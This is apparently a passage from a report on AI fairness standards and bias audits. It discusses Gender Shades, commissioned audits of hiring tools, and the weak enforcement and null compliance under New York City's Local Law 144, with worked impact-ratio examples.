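Standards can be useful without deciding how much inequality is acceptable. A shared vocabulary would help practitioners who confuse disparate impact with equal opportunity. A standard way of counting applicants would make results comparable. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and a tool passes 500 from A and 400 from B, for an impact ratio of 0.80. If 100 people in A and 200 in B gave up halfway through an online test, a vendor could leave them out of the count. The selection rates would then be 500 / 900 and 400 / 800, and the ratio would be 0.90. Both ratios are arithmetically correct, but an employer comparing two vendors needs both vendors to count dropouts the same way.

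Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) build on this idea in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*. They argue that standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to answer hard ethical questions themselves. But if these bodies only record existing consensus, they leave the hard questions to developers and may give the public a false sense of safety. Laux and colleagues prefer standards that set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to the decision, with a better claim to make it, could judge whether a system is acceptable.

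For the screening tool, such a standard might require every vendor to publish the impact ratio, along with the true positive rate and precision for each group. A vendor could no longer calculate a dozen metrics and advertise only the best one. An employer, a union or a regulator could decide which figure matters most for the job.

Disclosure works only if somebody with power reads the figures and acts on them. A rejected applicant may not know which tool the employer used, and an employer in a hurry may buy the cheapest one whatever its figures. Choosing which metrics to disclose is itself a value choice, though a less consequential one than setting a pass mark, and for bias it still seems the better job for a standards committee. If society wants a minimum impact ratio, legislators can set one and refer to the standard for how to calculate it.

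### Do standards change outcomes?

No published study appears to show that applicants, borrowers or patients get fairer decisions from organisations that adopt or certify to any of these AI standards. Most of the standards are only a few years old, and EN 18286 has had legal effect for less than two months.

Older management-system standards provide some indirect evidence. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,000 American industrial plants and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, cut their pollution more than the others did. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that those that adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, were more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total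 cost of injuries did not.

Companies chose whether to adopt these standards, so better management may explain part of the difference, although both studies tried to account for that. The pollution result is more encouraging, because ISO 14001 doesn't set emission limits either. But American plants already had to report their emissions, so managers could see whether a new procedure was working. A certified AI vendor that doesn't know which groups its applicants belong to has no comparable figure to improve.

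## What can an audit establish?

An audit can establish whether a particular system met stated criteria when it was tested. In the best-documented case, researchers published the error rates of three companies' software, and all three released more accurate versions within months. Few AI audits have had such a clear effect, and at least one company described its audit inaccurately in a press release.

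### Who audits, and what they examine

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, with the aim of holding someone accountable. The auditor only has to be separate from the team that built the system, so a company's own employees can carry out internal audits. In a commissioned audit, an outsider examines the system under a contract with the company. Birhane and colleagues class commissioned auditors as internal too, because the contract ties them to the company. Independent external auditors, such as journalists and academics, have no contract and choose their own targets.

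Auditors can examine a system's outputs or an organisation's process. Suppose the applicant-screening tool has an impact ratio of 0.6. Someone who audits the outputs would find that figure, but wouldn't learn whether the vendor already knew about it. Someone who audits the process, as certification bodies do, might find that the vendor had calculated the ratio every quarter and never acted on it, but might never check whether 0.6 was right.

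Internal checks can work without the public knowing about them. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* reports that Amazon found its CV-analysis tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down. The public learned of this only a few years later, from a Reuters reporter.

### An audit from the inside

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, set out a five-stage procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* for internal audits before a product's release. Each stage produces documents that a later reader can check. The last column of the table applies the procedure to the screening tool.

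| Stage | What the auditors do | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the intended use, the principles that apply and who could be harmed | The vendor promises fair hiring but hasn't considered people with gaps in their CVs |
| Mapping | Identify and interview the people involved, and start a list of possible failures | One team chose managers' ratings as the target, and another set the pass mark |
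| Artifact collection | Gather datasheets, model cards and design records, and ask for any that are missing | Nobody recorded how managers arrived at the ratings |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | Group B's selection rate is 0.6 times group A's |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree a plan with the engineers | The vendor needs work samples before it can release the tool |

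The practice of listing possible failures comes from aerospace and other safety-critical industries, where engineers try to foresee faults before a product is in use. The auditors rate each risk by how likely and how severe it is. For a hiring tool, occasionally rejecting a qualified applicant for having an unusual job title might be a moderate risk, while rejecting most people returning from long illness would be a high one.

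The audit's final stage can end with a decision to abandon the product. Raji and colleagues describe two invented clients of a consultancy. One wants a photo booth that detects smiles. Remedies could include more varied training data and keeping the feature off unless a customer turns it on. The other wants to predict child abuse. A mistake there could separate a family or leave a child in danger, so the consultancy might cancel the project. Because the cases are invented, they explain the method but do not test whether it prevents harm.

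Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models, and they can raise a problem before it harms anyone. But they work for the same company as the people they audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this makes objectivity difficult, and that audits can turn into reputation management. Their paper also does not specify how close to parity two groups' results must be, so the company has to set that threshold.

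### Gender Shades, step by step

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known independent audit, had a narrow scope. It tested whether software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ labels faces in photographs as male or female equally well for men and women with lighter and darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru had the same access as any customer. They submitted photographs and recorded the labels that came back.

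To build their test set, Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified their skin types. In an existing US government test set, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, while 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. A test set with that mix can hide a serious fault. IBM's software mislabelled 12.1% of the parliamentarians, but with the same error rate for each subgroup, it would have mislabelled only about 5% of the people in the government set.

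Each company's software mislabelled between 20.8% and 34.7% of the faces of darker-skinned women, and at most 0.8% of those of lighter-skinned men. The European photographs tended to be better, which might have explained the gap, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only the South African photographs, which were consistently good. Microsoft's software still mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women, and it made no mistakes on anyone else.

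In December 2017, the researchers sent the companies a copy of the paper that didn't name them, which gave them time to respond before the researchers named them publicly in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. Nobody had given the companies the photographs in the meantime.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | Error, all faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
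|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

All three named companies made their software more accurate overall and narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups. Every company's software still had its highest error rate on darker-skinned women.

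IBM said it had cut its error rate nearly tenfold, according to The Mercury News' *Less biased facial recognition?* (2018). In IBM's own version of the audit, the error rate for darker-skinned women was 3.46%, about a tenth of the 2017 figure, but IBM counted only the labels in which its software had more than 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini counted every label and found that the error rate had roughly halved. The audit report therefore needs to state the auditor's rule for uncertain cases, and the company shouldn't be able to change that rule for the retest.

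### Did the audit cause the improvement?

Microsoft's software mislabelled about 56 of some 270 darker-skinned women in 2017, and only about four in 2018. Chance can't explain changes this large, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement the audit caused, because the companies might have been improving their software anyway.

Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not name, are a weak comparison for the companies it did name because nobody tested them in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% that year, it would have fallen by about 19 percentage points, as much as Microsoft's. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit, which means Kairos also knew about the problem. With only two unnamed companies, one unusual case could change the result.

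The companies' own statements are better evidence of the audit's influence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so the audit very probably affected what they fixed and when. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once pressured each of them to keep up.

The prospect of publicity may have influenced companies before the study came out. IBM released a new version in 66 days, early enough for Buolamwini to present that version's results when the study was published, while Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ took 190. But the same companies received both private notice and public criticism, so the comparison can't separate the effect of learning about a fault from the effect of embarrassment. To separate the two, researchers would need to notify a random half of vendors privately and name the rest publicly.

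Because the study was public, other people could also use it as evidence. Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to three federal agencies.

The repair covered only what the audit had tested. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms. In one task, the algorithms judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. A company could also cause new harm while fixing the fault. IBM built a more varied set of faces from photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had not agreed to that use.

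### Two commissioned audits of hiring tools

Commissioned audits can examine a system much more thoroughly than Gender Shades did, but the contract may also limit how thorough they are. Brookings compares two audits of companies that sell hiring assessments, HireVue and Pymetrics.

| | HireVue | Pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | ORCAA, a specialist auditing firm | Researchers at Northeastern University |
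| Examined | Documents about one assessment | Source code, data, documents and seven models |
| Other work | Discussions with staff and outside stakeholders | Tests with artificial data |
| Payment | A contract with HireVue | A grant, paid before the results |
| Publication | Readers had to accept a nondisclosure agreement | A public paper, though code and data stayed confidential |

ORCAA concluded from the documents that the HireVue assessment met a legal standard for non-discrimination. It did not analyse HireVue's data, test its models or look at the kinds of model most likely to be biased. Brookings says HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release. An employer who read only the release could have believed ORCAA had cleared the company's products.

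Pymetrics asks applicants to play twelve short games and uses models to find those who play like an employer's best current staff. The company promised that every model it deployed would have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 in tests on past players. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined five questions about that promise and found that the software met the 0.8 threshold and had reasonable safeguards against mistakes and deliberate misuse. Four of the paper's eight authors worked at Pymetrics, although the paper states that they didn't alter the audit's methods or results.

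This finding is useful but limited in scope. The audit covered tests that Pymetrics ran before deploying a model, so it didn't establish the impact ratio among people who later applied for a job. A ratio of 0.8 also doesn't show that the games identify people who would do the job well. Each employer chose the staff it considered its best, typically 50 to 100 people, and could have overlooked capable people from one group, as the managers in the earlier example did.

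The number of models an auditor tests also matters. Suppose a vendor has 100 models and five are biased. An auditor who picks seven at random will miss all five about 69% of the time, and would need to test 45 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The Northeastern researchers partly avoided this problem by reading the code that Pymetrics used to build its models, but an auditor who has only the finished models needs a much larger sample.

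When a company pays its own auditor, there is a conflict of interest even if both are honest, because the auditor needs to be hired again. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but approving false accounts can damage their reputation or lead to a lawsuit. Brookings points to the damage Ernst & Young suffered after missing an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard. Discrimination that an AI auditor misses is much less likely to be discovered, because rejected applicants rarely have the data to prove unfair treatment. Brookings recommends that companies pay auditors before the results are known, that auditors have no other business with those companies, and that auditors control what they publish.

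### What outsiders can and can't find out

Outsiders can learn a lot just by sending inputs to a system. Suppose a researcher submits 1,000 pairs of CVs to the screening tool, and the CVs in each pair differ only in signs of belonging to group A or B. In 940 pairs, the tool treats both versions alike. In 45 pairs it passes only the A version, and in 15 it passes only the B version. The pairs that got the same result don't help to show which group the tool favours, so the test uses the other 60:

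z = (45 − 15) / √(45 + 15) ≈ 3.9

If the tool were equally likely to favour either version, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand tries. Without seeing any code, the researcher has good evidence that signs of group membership change some decisions.

An outside auditor who tests a hiring tool with pairs of invented applicants can't calculate the impact ratio for real applicants, who differ in more ways than her pairs do. She also can't find out whether the vendor trained the tool on managers' ratings or rejected a fairer version because it was slower. Raji and colleagues point out that external auditors usually see only a model's outputs, since companies often protect training data and earlier versions as trade secrets. Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' medical records to find the bias in a health algorithm, and querying the algorithm would not have revealed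 it.

| Question about the screening tool | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does changing a name change the decision? | The ability to submit CVs |
| What is the impact ratio among real applicants? | Records of applicants' groups and results |
| Did the vendor choose a poor target? | Training data and design records, plus a better measure of performance |
| Do recruiters follow the scores evenly? | The employer's interview records and access to staff |

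Outsiders may also lose the access they have. Testing a product in ways its terms of service forbid carries legal risks. In August 2021, Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. A company that grants access voluntarily can later withdraw it.

### Negotiated independence at AI companies

Outside evaluators of advanced AI models often negotiate for access that ordinary customers don't have. METR, an independent organisation that tests such models, reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR a version that included five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*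 (2026) that it tries to indicate where a conclusion relies on evidence the public can't see.

METR published its original and updated reviews and described the differences between them. It expected Anthropic to revise the public risk report to reflect the changes covered in the updated review, and said it would publish again if the company made other changes that affected its opinion. Readers can therefore follow the exchange between evaluator and company, but they still can't judge the confidential passages.

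METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models. METR lists its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, as a partnership with the developer. It evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement, and didn't need permission because anyone can download them.

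Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models before release. It describes this work as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods. Testing before release has an advantage over auditing a finished product because the company can still change or delay the model. But evaluators also depend on the company for access to the next model, which could discourage harsh conclusions even if the company doesn't pay them. Readers of any such report need to know who chose the questions, who could remove text, and whether the company could delay publication or end the evaluator's access.

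### Do audits lead to accountability?

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022 and reviewed the work of regulators, journalists, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups. They conclude that it is fairly uncommon for an audit to lead to results such as a redesigned product, a recall or a ban. Their academic sample left out journals such as *Science*, which published the health-algorithm study, so it may miss some of the most influential audits. Some companies may also have fixed faults without saying so.

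Audits seem more likely to have consequences when someone has decided their purpose beforehand. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) draws this lesson from Birhane and colleagues, who argue that auditors should plan beyond the evaluation itself. It also notes that audits outside universities often lead to significant sanctions, such as the UK data protection regulator's 2023 fine against TikTok for misusing children's data. A regulator can demand records and impose a penalty, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru could only publish their findings and hope the companies would respond.

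The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, objects to making audits the centre of AI policy. Its first complaint is that audits shift work from companies to people with far fewer resources. Gender Shades supports this complaint, since two researchers assembled the test data and found a fault that three companies could have found themselves. Rules that give researchers access to company data have the same drawback if nobody funds the research, and they can let companies decide who counts as a researcher.

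AI Now also argues that audits can make a harmful system look legitimate. An auditor may confirm that a screening tool treats two groups alike without asking whether an employer should use it at all. Where no law or standard defines the harm, the company can steer the audit towards the questions least likely to embarrass it. Cathy O'Neil, who founded ORCAA, has said she would never take on an audit of Facebook because its harms are too widespread and varied to fit any simple template.

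These are good reasons not to rely on audits alone, but weaker reasons to abandon them. AI Now itself credits independent audits, including Gender Shades, with a pivotal role in campaigns against harmful AI. It is more favourable to inspections where a regulator checks whether a company broke a clearly defined rule, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the algorithms used by the travel site Trivago. Even these inspections require someone to examine the algorithm.

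An employer that commissions an audit of its screening tool can address some of these objections in the contract. Before anyone has seen a result, it can agree with the auditor which findings would require it to suspend the tool, when the auditor will test the tool again, and that the auditor may publish a correction if the employer or vendor describes the report inaccurately.

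## What happened when New York City required bias audits?

Few employers published an audit, and the published audits are poor evidence of whether a particular employer's tool treats applicants fairly. Local Law 144 lets employers decide whether it applies to them. It sets no passing score, and an employer that gets a bad result can keep using the tool. The city also did little to check whether employers complied.

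### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, took three attempts to finalise the rules, and enforcement began in July 2023. The law and the rules both appear in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021). They cover software that uses statistics or AI to score, rank, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion, but only if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rules, an employer does this if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

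The employer in the running example lets its tool choose who gets an interview, so the law applies. A second employer that bought the same tool but gave equal weight to its score, a recruiter's rating and a work test would not need an audit, because the score wouldn't outweigh the other two. A points system is also exempt if people set all the weights by hand. Groves and colleagues note in *Auditing Work* (2024) that this exemption applies even if someone chose the weights in order to discriminate.

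An employer with a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it no more than a year before using it. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The employer must post a summary on its website, including the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability.

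The auditor may also leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, perhaps because a single selection can noticeably change a small group's impact ratio. In the city's own worked example, the tool selects seven of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, and their impact ratio is 0.79. If the tool had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must state which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, and allow applicants to request a different selection process. The employer can refuse that request unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it to agree, although some accounts call this a right to opt out.

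The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts separately, so an employer that used one tool without an audit for a year could owe about $547,000. How to count missing notices is less clear. If each one is a separate violation, an employer that failed to notify 2,000 applicants living in the city could owe another $1 million even at $500 each.

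None of these fines depends on the audit's results. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 can post the figure and keep using the tool. Applicants can still sue under discrimination law, and the city's Commission on Human Rights can act, but Local Law 144 itself relies on publicity. Its supporters expected job seekers to avoid employers with bad results, and employers and vendors to improve their tools in response.

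### Null compliance

About five months after enforcement began, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%), according to *Null Compliance* (2024) by Wright, Muenster and colleagues.

The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use a covered tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided its tool was exempt, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have commissioned an audit and chosen not to publish it, sent its notices by email, or posted the documents somewhere hard to find. Only some of these are violations. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for such cases, where the public can't tell whether an employer complied.

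Of the 391 employers surveyed, 18 had posted the required audit. That is 4.6% of the employers covered by the law if all 391 used covered tools, and 100% if only those 18 did. The higher figure is hard to believe, given how common hiring software is, but the survey data aren't enough to determine the actual share.

Null compliance also makes the published results hard to interpret. The students found 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, and 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and half of them get a ratio below 0.8. If all 50 with good results publish but only five of the others do, 91% of the published audits will have good results.

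Employers have reason to be selective, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue. Wright and colleagues point out that such a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines. Even without that risk, an employer might save money by ignoring the law. Suppose an audit costs $10,000 a year and the city fines one in 100 offenders the full $547,000. An offender would then pay about $5,500 on average.

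### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, is the largest study of the audits themselves. The researchers searched for about 18 months and found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. The reports included audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry survey had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may not be covered by the law, so the gap doesn't show how many companies broke it.

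DCWP keeps no public list of audits, and the team spent hundreds of hours looking for them. Some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the team could check their copy of its data. The law requires employers to publish the date they began using a tool, but the team couldn't find that date for 86% of the audits. For 62%, they couldn't tell which job the tool was for.

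In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the students' finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios (the city's example has 23). If an audit has 20 ratios and each has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. This assumes that the ratios vary independently, which is not quite true. Some low ratios will also come from small groups, like the 17 women in the city's example. All the low ratios came from comparisons that involved race, and none from comparing men and women alone.

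### Missing applicants

Of the 116 audits, 83% were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation, and several audits left out far more applicants than they included.

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men, 129 of 300 women, and 100 of 300 applicants whose sex is unknown. The published impact ratio for women is 0.43 / 0.50 = 0.86. The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions about the applicants whose sex is unknown.

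| Who the 300 are | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 200 of 400 (50%) | 129 of 300 (43%) | 0.86 |
| Half men and half women, with equal selection rates | 250 of 550 (45%) | 179 of 450 (40%) | 0.88 |
| All men | 300 of 700 (43%) | 129 of 300 (43%) | 1.00 |
| All women | 200 of 400 (50%) | 229 of 600 (38%) | 0.76 |

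The true ratio could therefore be below four-fifths even though the published one is 0.86. A reader of the audit would have even less information than the table includes, because the law requires the auditor to publish the number of unknown applicants but not how many of them the tool selected. If all 300 were women and the tool had rejected them all, the ratio would be 129 / 600 divided by 0.50, or 0.43.

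Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many applicants' group was unknown. When they assumed, for each group in turn, that all the unknown applicants belonged to it, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show that a published ratio of 0.86 does little to rule out a true ratio below 0.8, but neither estimates how many tools are biased.

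The researchers recommend that auditors publish selection rates for applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and a range for each impact ratio. Both would take little extra work, since the auditor or vendor already has the results.

### Pooled data and invented data

The rules allow several employers to share one audit, which can combine applicants for different jobs at different companies. Suppose a tool passes 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 480 of 1,000 from group B at a large employer, for an impact ratio of 0.96. A small employer hiring for a different kind of job uses the same tool, which passes 50 of its 100 applicants from A and 25 of its 100 from B, for a ratio of 0.50. Combined, the tool passes 550 of 1,100 applicants from A and 505 of 1,100 from B, for a ratio of about 0.92. The small employer can post that figure without telling its applicants that the tool passes those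 from B half as often as those from A.

Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data, if any, was in its audit. They also found identical results in reports that different employers had posted. Audits of HireVue's tools for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some underlying analyses, though the reports didn't make this clear.

Small employers may need pooled data, but the auditor could report each employer's results next to the pooled ones, with a warning about small sample sizes.

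If there isn't enough real data, an auditor may use test data, which the rules define as any data that didn't come from using the tool on real candidates. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. If 1,000 people in each group get random scores, about 500 in each will score above the median and the impact ratio will be close to 1.0, however biased the real tool is. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

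An auditor could instead run the real tool on matched pairs of CVs. The rules don't require this, and they don't forbid random numbers.

Companies sometimes claimed much more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

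### The wrong cut-off

When a tool gives scores, the auditor has to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. But an employer with 2,000 applicants rarely interviews 1,000 of them, so the score needed for an interview is usually higher than the median.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply, and 500 from each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, of whom 130 are from group A and 70 from group B.

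| Cut-off | Passed in A | Passed in B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, as the rules require | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Top 200, as the employer uses | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) | 0.54 |

This can happen if scores in group A are more spread out, with more people at both the top and the bottom. The gap at the top is very unlikely to be due to chance (z = 4.5). The employer can still publish the 1.0 and comply with the rules.

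The audit can also make an employer look worse than it is, if the tool ranks the groups very differently around the median but similarly at the top. Gerchick and colleagues recommend comparing the groups across the whole range of scores, with measures that reflect how employers use the tool. An auditor who has the scores can do this with very little extra work, but employers would have to disclose their cut-offs, and a vendor might not know them.

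### The auditors' side

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts involved with the law. Auditors had great difficulty getting data. The law requires employers to commission the audits, mainly because few vendors are based in New York, where the city could regulate them. But the vendor usually holds the model and often much of the data, so an auditor may have a contract with a company that can't supply what the audit needs.

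The interviewees also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The rules require no licence or training, but they bar anyone who helped develop or use the tool, or who works for or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. Some auditors wanted to help clients make their tools fairer, but the law requires only a report, so they had to sell that help as a separate service.

Industry lobbying had already narrowed the law's scope by the time auditors started work. Groves and colleagues conclude that most companies considered their tools exempt under the final definition. Of the 46 public comments they analysed on the last draft of the rules, seven came from developers, six from employment law firms and thirteen from civil society groups, while labour unions had little presence. Some of the researchers had contributed to those comments, so they weren't neutral observers, and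 auditors have a commercial interest in a law that covers more tools. However, anyone can check the complaint about scope by reading the definition, which an employer could easily avoid.

### The state checks the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

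DCWP had looked at the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and whether the companies had posted the results properly. DCWP had a formal workbook for such checks but hadn't used it, and it hadn't consulted the city's technology office.

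Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled. The agency's check therefore couldn't have caught an employer that used a covered tool and published no audit, which is probably the more serious violation.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find offenders, but it received only two about hiring tools, Hoodline (2026) reports. State auditors made test complaints through 311, the city's public helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even if 311 worked perfectly, it would probably receive few complaints, because applicants who never received a notice have no obvious way of knowing that software rejected them.

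The agency replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. But an agency that checks only published audits will find little evidence of missing ones. DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, or to commit to fully investigating the possible violations that state auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

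Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have been more active. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The Comptroller's view seems more convincing, because the law lets the city's lawyers go to court over violations without requiring a complaint, and DCWP itself blamed its limited resources.

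### Enforcement in 2026

The city has since become more ambitious about regulating technology. Sam Levine, a former consumer protection chief at the Federal Trade Commission, now runs DCWP, and its budget and staff have grown. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale warns clients that it expects more aggressive investigations and advises them to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

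Hoodline reported in May that a City Council bill would create an office of AI oversight within DCWP to handle complaints and recommend enforcement. The bill would make it easier to report an employer, but applicants would still need to know they had something to report. No fine under Local Law 144 appears to be public, and DCWP's recent campaigns have focused more on pricing and subscriptions than on hiring.

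### Did the law achieve anything?

The law made some audit results public and created a market for auditors. Wright and colleagues credit it with both, despite their criticisms.

The law has made useful data public. Before it, a reader of HireVue's audit had to accept a nondisclosure agreement. Now researchers can compare results from 22 vendors, and Gerchick and colleagues have released their dataset for anyone to check. Many of the faults described here became known only because the law forced some employers to publish their audits. The data have been much more useful to researchers than to job seekers, who would have to find the right report and then work out whether it covered the job they wanted. Some audits may also be taken down. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that two of 25 companies on a public tracker had removed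 theirs.

The market's value is harder to defend. The researchers identified 11 auditing firms, three of which produced more than half the reports. Employers choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who insisted on the real cut-off could lose the contract to one who used the median. The market might work better if the city rejected poor audits, because employers would then have a reason to pay for good ones.

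Nobody has shown that the law made hiring fairer or less fair. Researchers can't tell from the audits, because few tools have comparable results from before and after the law, and employers chose which results to publish. Some employers may have stopped using AI tools to avoid the law. That would help applicants only if the recruiters who replaced the tools were less biased, and no law requires employers to disclose how biased their recruiters are.

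### Which faults could a better law fix?

Some of the problems come from choices New York made that another city could make differently. Others would affect any law that relies on audits.

| Problem | Source | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law applies | This law | A broader definition, and a duty to register tools before using them |
| Audits are hard to find and easy to replace | This law | A public archive run by the enforcement agency |
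| The median hides gaps at the real cut-off | This law | Results at the cut-offs employers use |
| Random numbers can count as test data | This law | Minimum standards for test data |
| A bad result has no consequence | This law | A duty to investigate, change or stop using the tool |
| Applicants don't state their race or sex | Partly this law | Results for unknown applicants, with a range for each ratio |
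| Some groups are too small for reliable statistics | Audits in general | Several years of data, though the tool may change in the meantime |
| Recruiters and other tools also affect who gets hired | Audits in general | An audit of the whole hiring process |
| An impact ratio doesn't show who could do the job | Audits in general | Separate evidence, such as work samples |

Most of the first five remedies would cost little compared with the audits themselves, so New York's experience is a better argument against this law than against mandatory audits in general. Stricter enforcement alone wouldn't be enough, because the additional reports would still use the median and leave out unknown applicants, and an employer could still post a ratio of 0.6 and change nothing.

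A duty to act on bad results would be the most important change and the hardest to write. If the law banned every tool with a ratio below 0.8, it would ban even the perfect tool in the running example, whose ratio is 0.6. Such a ban would also encourage employers to pool their data or choose a test that produced a better number. A duty to investigate a low ratio and publish the reasons for keeping the tool would let employers keep such a tool. But this duty would need an agency willing to read those reasons and reject bad ones, and until at least mid-2025 DCWP was barely checking the numbers.

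## What do binding laws add?

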